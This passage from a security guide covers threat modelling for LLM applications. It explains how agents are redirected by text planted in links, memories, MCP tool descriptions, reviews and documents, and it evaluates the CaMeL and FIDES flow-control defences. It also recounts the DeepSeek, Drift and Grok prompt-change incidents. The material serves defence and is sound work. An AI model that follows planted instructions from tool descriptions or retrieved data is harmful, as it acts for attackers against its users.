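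These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or how many later answers changed. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several behaviours that others had reported in Copilot. Its example of serious harm, a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a link clicked weeks earlier, is hypothetical.

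The assistant treats a prompt filled in by a link as if the customer had typed it, so the planted text arrives in the matrix's column for customer messages, which looked safest. It is easy to overestimate the safety of that column, because anyone who can get the customer to click a link can write to it. A careful team would separate typed messages from those filled in by a link, and wouldn't let the assistant save memories or buy anything based on the latter until the customer has reviewed the text.

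An attacker could want sensitive data as well as a recommendation. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports on CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that the security company Varonis disclosed in August 2026. The attack combined malicious links with planted memories to make Copilot leak such data. Microsoft has since fixed the flaws on its servers.

The inventory should treat memory much like the vector store, with a separate entry for people who can only add to it. Storing the origin and date of each note would also help. Copilot lets users see and delete their saved memories, but a note that a website is reliable looks the same whether the request to save it came from the user or the website. If the origin were stored with the note, the user could tell the difference, and the code that decides whether to offer the purchase function could check the origin too.

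### Tool descriptions as a source

The weather assistant's matrix still omits one source, the tool descriptions, which are part of the model's input and may come from another company. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that hide instructions in these descriptions.

Invariant Labs demonstrated the danger with an agent that could send and receive WhatsApp messages. The agent was connected to two MCP servers, a trusted one for WhatsApp and another that the attacker controlled. The attacker's server offered a harmless tool. After the user approved it, the server replaced it with a tool whose description manipulated the agent's use of WhatsApp.

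A tool's result reaches the model only after the tool has run. *MCPTox* (2025), which tests this kind of attack using descriptions aimed at real MCP servers, stresses that a description can take effect earlier, while the model is still deciding what to do. The malicious tool may therefore never run. A log of tool calls could show only the trusted WhatsApp tool, so an investigator would also need a copy of the descriptions the model received.

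Public tools sometimes come with instructions of this kind. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified six suspicious tool descriptions in mcp.so, a public registry. One included an instruction for the model to call another tool, which marks an email as handled, after finishing its current task. This might have been a developer's clumsy way of linking two steps, but it still shows that a tool's description can affect what the model does with other tools.

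Tool descriptions cause a problem for the rule about the least trusted input. A weather report enters the context window only when somebody asks about the weather, but the weather tool's description is there from the start. If the weather company wrote the description, applying the rule strictly would make the purchase function unavailable in every conversation. The shop can avoid this by writing the description itself, or by keeping a reviewed copy and using it until staff approve a new one.

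### How quickly the matrix grows

A matrix with five sources and four sinks has only 20 cells, but real agents can have many more tools. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) collected 1,360 MCP servers and found that they offered 12,230 tools, or about nine each. An agent connected to five average servers would have 45 tools. If every tool's result could influence a call to every tool, the matrix would have 2,025 cells before counting users, documents, descriptions or memory. That is too many to fill in carefully by hand, and the team would have to revise the matrix whenever a server added a tool.

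The team can shrink the matrix by grouping sources that the same people can write to, and sinks that could cause similar harm. Three weather services with the same rights, for example, can share one column. *Parasites in the Toolchain* sorted tools automatically in a similar way, using an LLM to identify those that take in outside text and those that can access private data. The analysis took about 75 seconds per tool. A team using such a program would still need to check its results, because one misclassified tool could cause the team to miss a whole row of dangers.

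Other programs look for the connections in an agent's code. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) describes several, including TaintP2X, which traces text from a model towards sensitive operations, and AgentFuzz, which searches for inputs that trigger them. These tools could fill in many of the cells, but code alone rarely shows who can write to a source. A program might detect that the agent reads a calendar but not that strangers can send invitations to it.

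### Useful functions that the rule forbids

The larger objection is that assuming the worst about every piece of outside text rules out much of what people want from an agent. A customer who hears that storms are coming may want to buy a raincoat, but under the strict rule, an agent that has read the weather report can't make the purchase. Brauchler acknowledged a version of this problem in 2024. The safest design was a model that takes in a user's text and returns a reply without access to anything else, but it was "limited in utility" and unlikely to last.

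Brauchler's main solution is to divide the work between two models. The first handles the customer's requests and can buy things, but never receives the weather report. The second reads the report and has no access to sensitive functions. The application code displays the second model's answer to the customer and gives the first model only a placeholder. When the customer asks for a raincoat, the second model reads the reviews and returns a product number, which the first model can use without receiving the text of the reviews.

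This prevents most of the attack, because a product number can't contain an instruction to buy 100 books. But a reviewer could still influence which number comes back, so the customer might buy a poor raincoat. The division also makes conversation more awkward. If the customer asks the first model whether the storms will last until evening, it can't answer from the report and has to pass the question to the second model.

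Where a team can't separate the functions, NCC Group recommends asking a person to confirm each change. Ordinary code, rather than the model, must generate the confirmation request. Brauchler's slides show an assistant that asks the user to approve a friend request and, once the user agrees, calls a function that transfers money. If the confirmation button had displayed the actual function, recipient and amount, the user could have seen that the action wasn't a friend request.

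*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a finer rule that may allow agents to do more. Under this rule, an agent may read and quote untrusted text, but that text can't authorise the protected parts of an action, such as the choice of tool, the recipient and whether someone has given approval. The weather report could supply the temperature in the assistant's answer but couldn't authorise an order. The team would have to choose the protected parts for every function, which would add detail to an already large matrix.

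Some developers might want to relax the worst-case assumption for models that resist attacks well. In Hossain and Haldar's main test, attacks succeeded in 68.9% of runs with OpenAI's gpt-4o, a 2024 model, and in none of the 90 runs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. But 90 failed attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, and an attacker who can post reviews can try many more than 90 times. Accepting that risk may be reasonable for an order that the customer can cancel. For account deletion, the strict rule causes little inconvenience, since few customers need to delete their account during an unrelated conversation.

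## Tracking data flows at run time in CaMeL and FIDES

To follow NCC Group's least-trusted-input principle, an application has to know whose text went into each model call. A diagram drawn in advance can show every possible flow but not which flows occur during a particular request, because an agent chooses its tool calls while it works. If the kettle shop's assistant can read files and send email, the diagram looks the same whether the assistant sends a customer an invoice or sends a stranger the wholesale prices.

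CaMeL and FIDES record actual data flows and check them before a tool runs. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which is from Google DeepMind. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System).

### CaMeL's plan and its graph

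Suppose the shop's sales manager asks an assistant to email the wholesale price list to Ana, a retailer, using the address in notes from a trade fair. The fair's organisers can edit the notes, so the address might not be Ana's.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how CaMeL handles this kind of request. A planning model receives the user's request but none of the data, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A simplified plan for the price list has four lines:

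```
notes   = read_file("fair-notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Ana's address", notes)
prices  = read_file("wholesale-prices")
send_email(to=address, attachment=prices)
```

CaMeL divides the work between two models, much as Brauchler's design does. The quarantined model in line 2 reads the notes but can't call tools, so all it can do is return a value. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It also builds a graph of which values came from which others:

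```
fair notes --> notes --> address --+
                                   +--> send_email
price file --> prices -------------+
```

For every value, the interpreter records the sources and the people who may read it. CaMeL's term for these records is capabilities.

| Line | Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | notes | Trade-fair file, which the organisers can edit | Sales staff, organisers |
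| 2 | address | The notes, through the quarantined model | Sales staff, organisers |
| 3 | prices | Price file, which only the manager can edit | Sales staff |

Before line 4 runs, the interpreter passes the call and these records to a policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call. A reasonable policy would allow a file to be sent only to people who may read it. If an organiser has replaced Ana's address, the plan and the graph stay the same, but the new address doesn't belong to a permitted reader, so the policy stops the email. An instruction in the notes to send a second email would fail earlier, because the planning model finished the plan without reading the notes.

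The policy also stops the email if the address really is Ana's, because Ana isn't one of the sales staff. The manager wanted Ana to have the prices, but no trusted source connects her to that address. The shop would have to add Ana's address to the file's permitted readers or ask the manager to approve the email.

A plan can contain branches, so it still maps the possible flows, but only for one request. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for CaMeL's plans on simpler tasks, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that didn't run in a given run of the plan.

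The CaMeLoT program checks the possible flows in a plan before anything runs. For example, it can reject a plan that disconnects a computer from the network without first getting approval. This avoids running most of a plan before a policy stops it. CaMeLoT assumes a loop may repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans. CaMeL still checks the actual flows at run time, because some facts, such as who may read a file, may be unknown until a tool returns the file.

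### Labels and hidden values in FIDES

The planning model in FIDES proposes one tool call at a time, and it may read some of the results before choosing the next. FIDES therefore labels the model's context window as well as the individual values.

A label has two parts. The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality part can be simply public or secret, but Costa and colleagues also use a more detailed version that lists the people who may read the data. When the system makes a new value out of two others, it combines their labels:

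$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = (\max(i_1, i_2),\; R_1 \cap R_2)$$

Here *i* is the integrity, where untrusted ranks above trusted, and *R* is the set of permitted readers. The result is no more trusted and no less secret than any of its inputs. A summary of the fair notes and the price list would be untrusted because of the notes and readable only by sales staff because of the price list.

FIDES tracks trust flow cautiously, giving the model's output the combined label of everything in the context window. A single untrusted email would then taint every later decision. To prevent this, FIDES hides any tool result whose label is stricter than that of the context window. It stores the result in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can then pass the variable to a tool, or ask a quarantined model to extract something from it, without seeing the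 result itself.

For the price list, the steps look like this:

| Step | Integrity | Who may read the result | What the planning model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager makes the request | Trusted | Anyone | The full request |
| Tool reads the notes | Untrusted | Sales staff, organisers | The name `notes_1` |
| Quarantined model finds the address | Untrusted | Sales staff, organisers | The name `address_1` |
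| Tool reads the price file | Trusted | Sales staff | The name `prices_1` |
| Planning model proposes emailing `prices_1` to `address_1` | Decision trusted, address untrusted | – | The email tool's reply, if the policy allows the call |

The context window stays trusted and public throughout, so the decision to send an email is trusted too. Whether FIDES sends it depends on the policy. Costa and colleagues describe one that requires both the decision and the recipient's address to be trusted, which would block this email. For email, their tests used a looser policy, which allows a call if the recipients may read the data, or if the planning model made the decision in a trusted context, regardless of the labels on the address and attachment. Under that policy, the assistant would send the price list to whatever address the notes contained, even an attacker's, although the address would be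 correctly labeled as untrusted.

In some tasks, the planning model's next step depends on what a hidden value contains. For example, a user might ask the assistant to create a calendar event if an email requests a meeting. The quarantined model can answer yes or no, and the planning model can open only that answer. A policy may allow this small risk, since a yes or no can't hold an instruction. If the planning model opens the whole email instead, its context window becomes untrusted.

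### Results on AgentDojo

Both designs have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks, and its attacks plant instructions in the data that an agent reads while doing them. Costa and colleagues paired each task with every attack goal from the same setting and ran everything five times. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a simple agent. FIDES allowed 21 with its policies switched off and none with them on. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three in the last case, but the researchers checked them and judged that none was genuine.)

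The cost was in unfinished work. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, using OpenAI's more capable o1 model.

| Setting | Simple agent, no policies | Simple agent, same policies | FIDES, same policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES's task completion rate was 16 percentage points higher than that of a simple agent under the same policies, so hiding values helps. It was still about 23 points lower than the unprotected agent's. The paper also reports a gap of only 6.3 points, but this was measured with the policies off, when some attacks get through.

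The perfect security score depended on unusually good labels. AgentDojo doesn't include labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company labelling its own data doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. The benchmark's attacks also planted instructions to call tools, rather than quietly replacing an address.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that comparisons like this are unfair because benchmarks leave out the human approvals that an unprotected agent in a real product usually needs before doing anything consequential. They counted these approvals and found that, with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without human help. FIDES completed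 50.1%, and a new version that considered the policies when planning completed 59.1%. This seems a fairer comparison for a company whose staff would otherwise have to approve each consequential action, but not for one that would have let the agent act alone.

Other groups have tested CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted its released code and ran the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own defence, SecureClaw. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran the banking tasks with two models. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the completed runs and finished 37.5% of ordinary tasks, about half as many as with the policies off. Both tests were run by people with competing designs, but in both, strict policies ruled out a lot of legitimate work.

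Garby and colleagues also worked out which part of the design stops the attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs of banking task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that a normal plan for the task would never contain, so writing the plan before reading the data is generally enough to stop it. Only the other 47 pairs really test value tracking, so a high overall score is weaker evidence that the tracking works than it seems.

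AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed in advance. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version that keeps rewriting an attack until it works. One filter that had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini let through 28% of the rewritten ones. Some defences that, like CaMeL and FIDES, restrict what an agent may do resisted the rewritten attacks better. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action to the document ("do whatever the email says"), and a defence has trouble telling an attacker's instruction from the user's wishes if the user hasn't expressed any.

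### Several agents working together

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The coordinator used one agent to read the applicant database and another to send messages, and all three ran CaMeL without extra policies. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

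The fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the records attached to the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. One of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that it might not resist attacks tailored to it. A diagram of such a system should use two arrows between agents, one for instructions and one for data, because a single arrow hides the mistake.

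Strict labels also tend to spread, a problem known as label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in networks of agents that remember everything they receive. When all messages went through a central coordinator, the coordinator soon picked up a secret label and passed it on to agents that never needed the secret. Linking agents directly reduced the spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents, but no layout prevented it entirely, and each added link must be monitored. The simulation contained no language models, so it shows how labels would spread under fixed rules but doesn't measure how many real tasks would fail.

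Kolluri and colleagues let the agent ask its user to relax a label by endorsing a piece of untrusted data, which then counts as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user misses a malicious item, the agent can carry it out without asking again. *APPA* (2026) keeps the strict labels and has the system search for a permitted way to continue after a policy blocks a call.

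### Attacks that follow the permitted flows

A reviewer who writes that a kettle leaks can change the assistant's summary of the reviews without adding an arrow to the graph. The shop wants the reviews to reach the summary and the summary to reach the customer. FIDES would label the summary untrusted, and the shop could display a warning, but the customer still wouldn't know whether the kettle leaks.

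AgentDojo includes a case like this. A user asks for a hotel booking, and an attacker has planted praise for a different hotel in the reviews. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Garby et al., 2026) reports that an agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack. According to Garby and colleagues, the CaMeL paper had reported the same case as one of its two successful injections. The other was a payment for which the user had told the agent to follow a document that the attacker had changed. Garby and colleagues' own system also failed on that payment, in two of 1,296 attacked runs. They consider these cases a limit of information tracking in general, which seems right, since in both the data went only where the user had asked.

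An attacker may also be able to choose between the flows in a plan. Garby and colleagues gave CaMeL a banking task that asked it to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. With the policies off, the planning model wrote a plan with a branch for every available tool, and an attacker who changed the file could pick the branch. Foerster and colleagues found a similar weakness in agents that use a screen, where a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could make the agent take the branch meant for real notices. Policies are hard to write for such agents because a click might log in, delete a file or do nothing, depending on what is under the pointer.

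A record of actual flows can miss leaks, because a step that doesn't run can also reveal information. Suppose a plan starts with the note "rich" and changes it to "not rich" if the customer's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the note as depending on the balance. If the plan then sends an email only when the note still says "rich", the recipient learns something about the balance. Garby and colleagues describe a leak of this type in CaMeL. To catch it, a checker has to consider possible flows, including those in the branch that didn't run. FIDES deliberately excludes such indirect leaks from its guarantee, because preventing them would block too many useful calls.

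### What people still have to write

People must decide what CaMeL and FIDES should protect, list those assets, label the data sources and write a policy for each tool that can do harm. A good asset inventory already contains much of this information. Its column for who can read an asset supplies the confidentiality label, and its columns for who can change or add to the asset supply the integrity label. FIDES can also use a set of possible writers as the integrity label, instead of "trusted" or "untrusted", and it combines two such sets by taking their union.

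The work is considerable even for a benchmark. Costa and colleagues assigned policies to 27 tools and used each email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although somebody might have shared it more widely. CaMeL also needs an exact description of what each tool returns, because the planning model writes the code that handles a tool's result before the tool has run. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to both of their benchmarks. They regard this as a modest one-time task, but a team would have to update the descriptions whenever a tool's output changed.

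CaMeL and FIDES label the user's request and the tool descriptions as trusted because their designs assume these are safe. As a result, neither system covers the tool poisoning that Invariant Labs demonstrated. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies trust in the initial prompt as a gap. CaMeL would therefore also trust the ready-made prompts that Microsoft found in web links.

The tracking also stops when data leaves the software that does it. If the interpreter writes the price list to a debugging log, the label protects that copy only if the logging system stores and enforces the label. The logging system probably won't do either if nobody has listed the log as an asset.

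## Chat logs and access tokens in the DeepSeek and Salesloft Drift incidents

In January 2025, researchers found that DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, had left a database of chatbot logs readable by anyone on the internet without a password. That August, attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chatbot, to take data from many companies. In both incidents, the valuable assets were in ordinary software beside the model, and a standard data-flow diagram could have shown the paths to them. Model behavior caused neither incident; there was no prompt injection, and no model revealed data it shouldn't have.

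### DeepSeek's open database

The cloud-security company Wiz found the database within minutes of starting to examine DeepSeek's public systems. Most of the roughly 30 web addresses it listed led to harmless things such as the chatbot's page and the documentation, but some also accepted connections on two ports that websites don't normally use. These ports led to the database, which ran on ClickHouse, software that companies often use to store and analyse logs. Anyone who connected could run commands on it.

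One table held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January. They included users' chats in plain text, API keys (secret strings that programs use to identify themselves to a service) and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Visitors had full control of the database, so they could presumably have altered the logs as well as read them. Wiz thought an attacker might also have been able to read passwords and files from the server, depending on the server's settings, but for ethical reasons it didn't try.

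One question can produce entries from several services, so a million entries doesn't mean a million conversations. No one outside DeepSeek seems to know how long the database was open. Wiz published its findings on 29 January, according to Fortune (2025), about three weeks after the oldest entry. But the database may have been open for only part of that time, or for longer if DeepSeek had deleted older entries. DeepSeek closed it promptly when Wiz got in touch. Wiz doesn't say whether anyone else had found it first.

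The kettle shop's level 1 diagram ended with flow 16, which carried a record of each turn to the log. The diagram had no flow out of the log, so it broke the rule that every store needs a reader. A fuller version for a service like DeepSeek's might include these flows, though the internal ones are guesses based on what the logs contained.

| Flow | From | To | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Chat service | Log database | Users' messages and the model's replies |
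| B | Other internal services | Log database | Keys, errors, operational details |
| C | Log database | Query interface | Entries that match a search |
| D | Query interface | Engineers | The same entries |
| E | Query interface | Anyone on the internet | The same entries, without a login |

A diagram based on design documents would probably omit flow E, as it would the way out of Copilot's sandbox. But flow D is enough for the team to ask how the query interface distinguishes engineers from strangers, and they can test the answer from outside the company, as Wiz did.

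An accurate inventory row for January 2025 would have made the problem hard to miss. The owner is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | Log database: chats, API keys, operational records |
| Owner | Head of infrastructure |
| Location | Database server, reachable from the internet |
| Who can read it | Anyone who connects |
| Who can change it | Anyone who connects |
| Harm if someone reads it | Private conversations leak; the keys may open other systems |
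| Harm if someone changes it | Engineers can't rely on the logs to investigate an attack |

Similar mistakes were still turning up in 2026. An open storage folder at the AI service 302.ai exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), though nobody has confirmed that a criminal copied the files. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI services exposed to the internet, of which only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate (a login check on the web connection). The other 98% weren't necessarily leaking data, since some may check visitors in a different way.

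### The theft of Drift's tokens

Companies use Salesloft's Drift on their websites to talk to visitors and turn them into sales leads. Drift saves the leads in the company's customer database, which is often run by Salesforce. To access the database, Drift needs an OAuth token, a string that lets one program use another service without a password. Drift held such tokens for many customers and for many services besides Salesforce.

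Salesloft's *Trust Center* describes how the thieves got the tokens, and Google's report on the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), explains what happened next.

1. Between March and June 2025, the intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. They downloaded code and added a guest user.
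2. They got into Drift's cloud account at AWS and took customers' tokens.
3. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce databases.
4. They searched the copied data for more credentials, including AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service.

The thieves had valid tokens, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce's own software. In September, investigators still didn't know how the thieves had gotten into the GitHub account.

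Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. By early September, The Hacker News had counted 22 companies that confirmed an impact. The number of organizations that lost data is probably between these two figures. Cloudflare (2025), a network company and one of the victims, puts it in the hundreds.

The part of the diagram that mattered looks roughly like this:

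```
                                    +--> Salesforce data of company 1
token store --> Drift application --+--> Salesforce data of company 2
     |                              +--> Slack, email, cloud storage ...
     |
     +--> thief --> the same services, without going through Drift
```

Salesloft could have drawn all of this in a data-flow diagram, which would have shown that one store of access tokens could open the data of many companies and so needed protection to match. In *Exploiting Authorization Sprawl Is the New Black*, Uren (2025) expects attacks in which one break-in harms many companies to become normal, because businesses depend on so many online services.

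When a connection uses a token, the diagram should show everything the token permits, whether or not the product uses it. Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website get in touch, but the stolen credential also allowed the thief to list every type of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account and export the text of its support cases. A customer could have drawn only the arrow from Drift to its own Salesforce data, and might easily have labelled it "new leads". That label would have described Drift's purpose correctly but greatly understated its access.

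Salesloft at first said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google reported that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. Krebs on Security (2025) lists Slack, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI among the other services involved. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens itself, but customers who had connected services with their own API keys had to cancel the keys one by one. To do that quickly, they needed to know which services they had connected.

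For one of those customers, the inventory row might look like this. The owner and Drift's needs are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | Drift's token for the company's Salesforce data |
| Owner | Sales operations manager |
| Location | Drift's cloud account, outside the company |
| What it opens | Support cases, customer contacts, list of staff |
| What Drift needs | Permission to add leads and look up contacts |
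| Where it works from | Any internet address |
| Who can cancel it | The company's Salesforce administrator; Salesloft |
| Harm if someone steals it | Customers' details leak, with any secrets in the support cases |

The token gives access to more than Drift needs, and it works from anywhere, although Drift's own requests came from a known set of addresses. Okta, a company that sells login software, had restricted its token to approved addresses. According to Trend Micro, the thieves tried to use that token and failed. The restriction takes little effort and is worth having, but it wouldn't have stopped a thief who sent the requests from inside Drift's own cloud account, which these thieves had already entered.

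Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reports that hackers have also been stealing model access tokens to run models on somebody else's account, a practice called "LLM-jacking". The kettle shop's inventory therefore needs a row for the key to its model provider, even if that key doesn't give access to customer data.

### Why logs collect every other asset

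Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to share passwords or keys in support cases, but customers paste in whatever might help solve their problem. When Cloudflare searched the stolen cases, it found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them.

The log of an LLM application collects secrets in the same way, along with much other data. If the shop's assistant gives bad advice about descaling, a developer who wants to know why needs to see everything the model received, so it is useful to log the complete request. This request is flow 12 in the level 1 diagram. It contains the system prompt (an asset in its own right), the tool definitions, the earlier conversation, the passage from the manual, the tool's result and whatever the customer typed. The shop may have set careful permissions for each of the stores these came from, but the log has a single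 set of permissions for everything in it. An engineer with access to the log can therefore read orders there without being allowed to open the orders database.

Logs of complete requests also contain many copies of the same text, because the application resends the conversation with each call. If a chat lasts *n* turns, with one call per turn, the first message appears in *n* entries, the second in *n* − 1, and so on. The total number of copies of the customer's messages is

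$$n + (n-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

After ten turns, the log holds 55 copies of ten messages. If the customer pasted a card number into the first message, the shop has to remove it from ten entries.

Large collections of text seem to end up containing working credentials wherever people assemble them. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, found 221,303 live credentials in 6,003 public datasets. These were datasets rather than logs, and their owners had published them on purpose, presumably without knowing they contained credentials.

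### Copies on other companies' machines

A conversation can also leak even if the shop never logged it. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes how the security company Dragos put decoy secrets into two million prompts and sent them to AI services. Some of the secrets were working AWS keys to empty accounts. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use these keys, so any attempt to use one showed that someone had read the prompt containing it.

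According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, attackers used secrets from prompts sent to three companies that host models, and none of the three knew about the theft until Dragos told them. Some of the stolen prompts carried a "Zero Data Retention" setting, which is supposed to stop the provider from storing them. In the largest case, the stolen keys included some from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. If so, the setting couldn't have protected them, because the attacker didn't need the provider to store them.

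Other leaks involved no break-in. Some sellers on a marketplace for cheap model access logged the requests they handled, and people tried the passwords in them by hand. A Chinese AI lab's systems opened secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention. Someone shared one of these links in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt containing it, which suggests that the lab had kept a copy.

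Dragos hasn't named the providers, so outsiders can't check the details. In response to the findings, OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many providers, removed three providers and stopped offering 125 endpoints (individual model services) as Zero Data Retention options. Neither company says whether the three removed providers are the ones in Dragos's findings.

This changes the diagram as well as the inventory. In the shop's version, flow 6 is a single arrow from the application code to the model. Dragos traced about 2,000 such routes, and several hundred passed through a system that it couldn't identify. A shop that uses a gateway should draw the gateway and the model host as separate processes, each with a possible log. Similarly, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a security incident at the model host Fireworks AI exposed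 some chats from Notion's assistant. A business whose diagram ended at Notion would have left out Fireworks AI, where the leak happened.

### How long to keep logs

Deleting conversations early limits what thieves, employers and courts can obtain. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) points out that employers may access stored chats through workplace tools and courts may access them through legal proceedings.

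But investigators need logs, sometimes old ones. At Cloudflare, the thief copied the support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the record of the export job 24 seconds later. Cloudflare worked out what had happened from the remaining logs. At Salesloft, the suspicious activity began on 22 March, five months before the company hired investigators. If Salesloft had deleted its access logs after 30 days, it would have lost the records of the attack's start. The company says it improved its logging afterwards.

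A team can avoid much of this conflict by separating access records from the text of conversations. Cloudflare's published timeline consists of times, network addresses and commands, with nothing that a customer wrote. The shop could keep records like these for a year and delete the conversations after a few weeks.

This works less well for attacks that arrive as text. To investigate an attack like EchoLeak, a company needs to know which email was in the context window. The log could store the email's identifier instead of its contents, and an investigator with permission could look up the email in the mailbox, unless somebody has deleted it. Identifiers don't help with messages typed into the chat, which may exist nowhere else. A planted memory may also take effect only after the deletion date of the conversation that planted it. In these cases the shop has to choose between privacy and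 a better chance of finding the cause.

The shop can remove some secrets before it writes the log. Cloudflare built tools that searched the stolen cases for text resembling its API tokens, and similar tools could check each message before storage. Such tools work best on keys with a recognisable format and would probably miss a customer's remark about an illness. The inventory row for the remaining text should include a deletion date, and someone has to check that the text is also deleted from the backups and any copy the model provider holds.

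## Prompts and weights as assets: the Grok prompt change and the distillation of Claude

Asset inventories often list the system prompt, which also ends up in logs, alongside the model's weights. Keeping both secret is important but doesn't fully protect them or the model's abilities. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, a change to Grok's prompt caused harm, and the company then published its prompts. Anthropic says that rival companies extracted Claude's abilities by asking it questions, which doesn't require a copy of the weights.

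### The change to Grok's prompt

One version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025, its replies about unrelated subjects, such as business software, began to include remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's explanation that someone made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The change bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes. xAI didn't name the person or publish the wording of the change.

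Someone with write access edited Grok's system prompt, the application code put the new text into the model's input, and the replies went out to users. A changed system prompt can affect every answer, whereas a planted product review affects only the answers that draw on it. The most important column in the prompt's inventory row is therefore the one for who can change it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

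xAI said it would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, so that the public could comment on each change. The company doesn't seem to have valued their secrecy much anyway. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, quotes a deleted post by xAI's Igor Babuschkin, who wrote that the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do.

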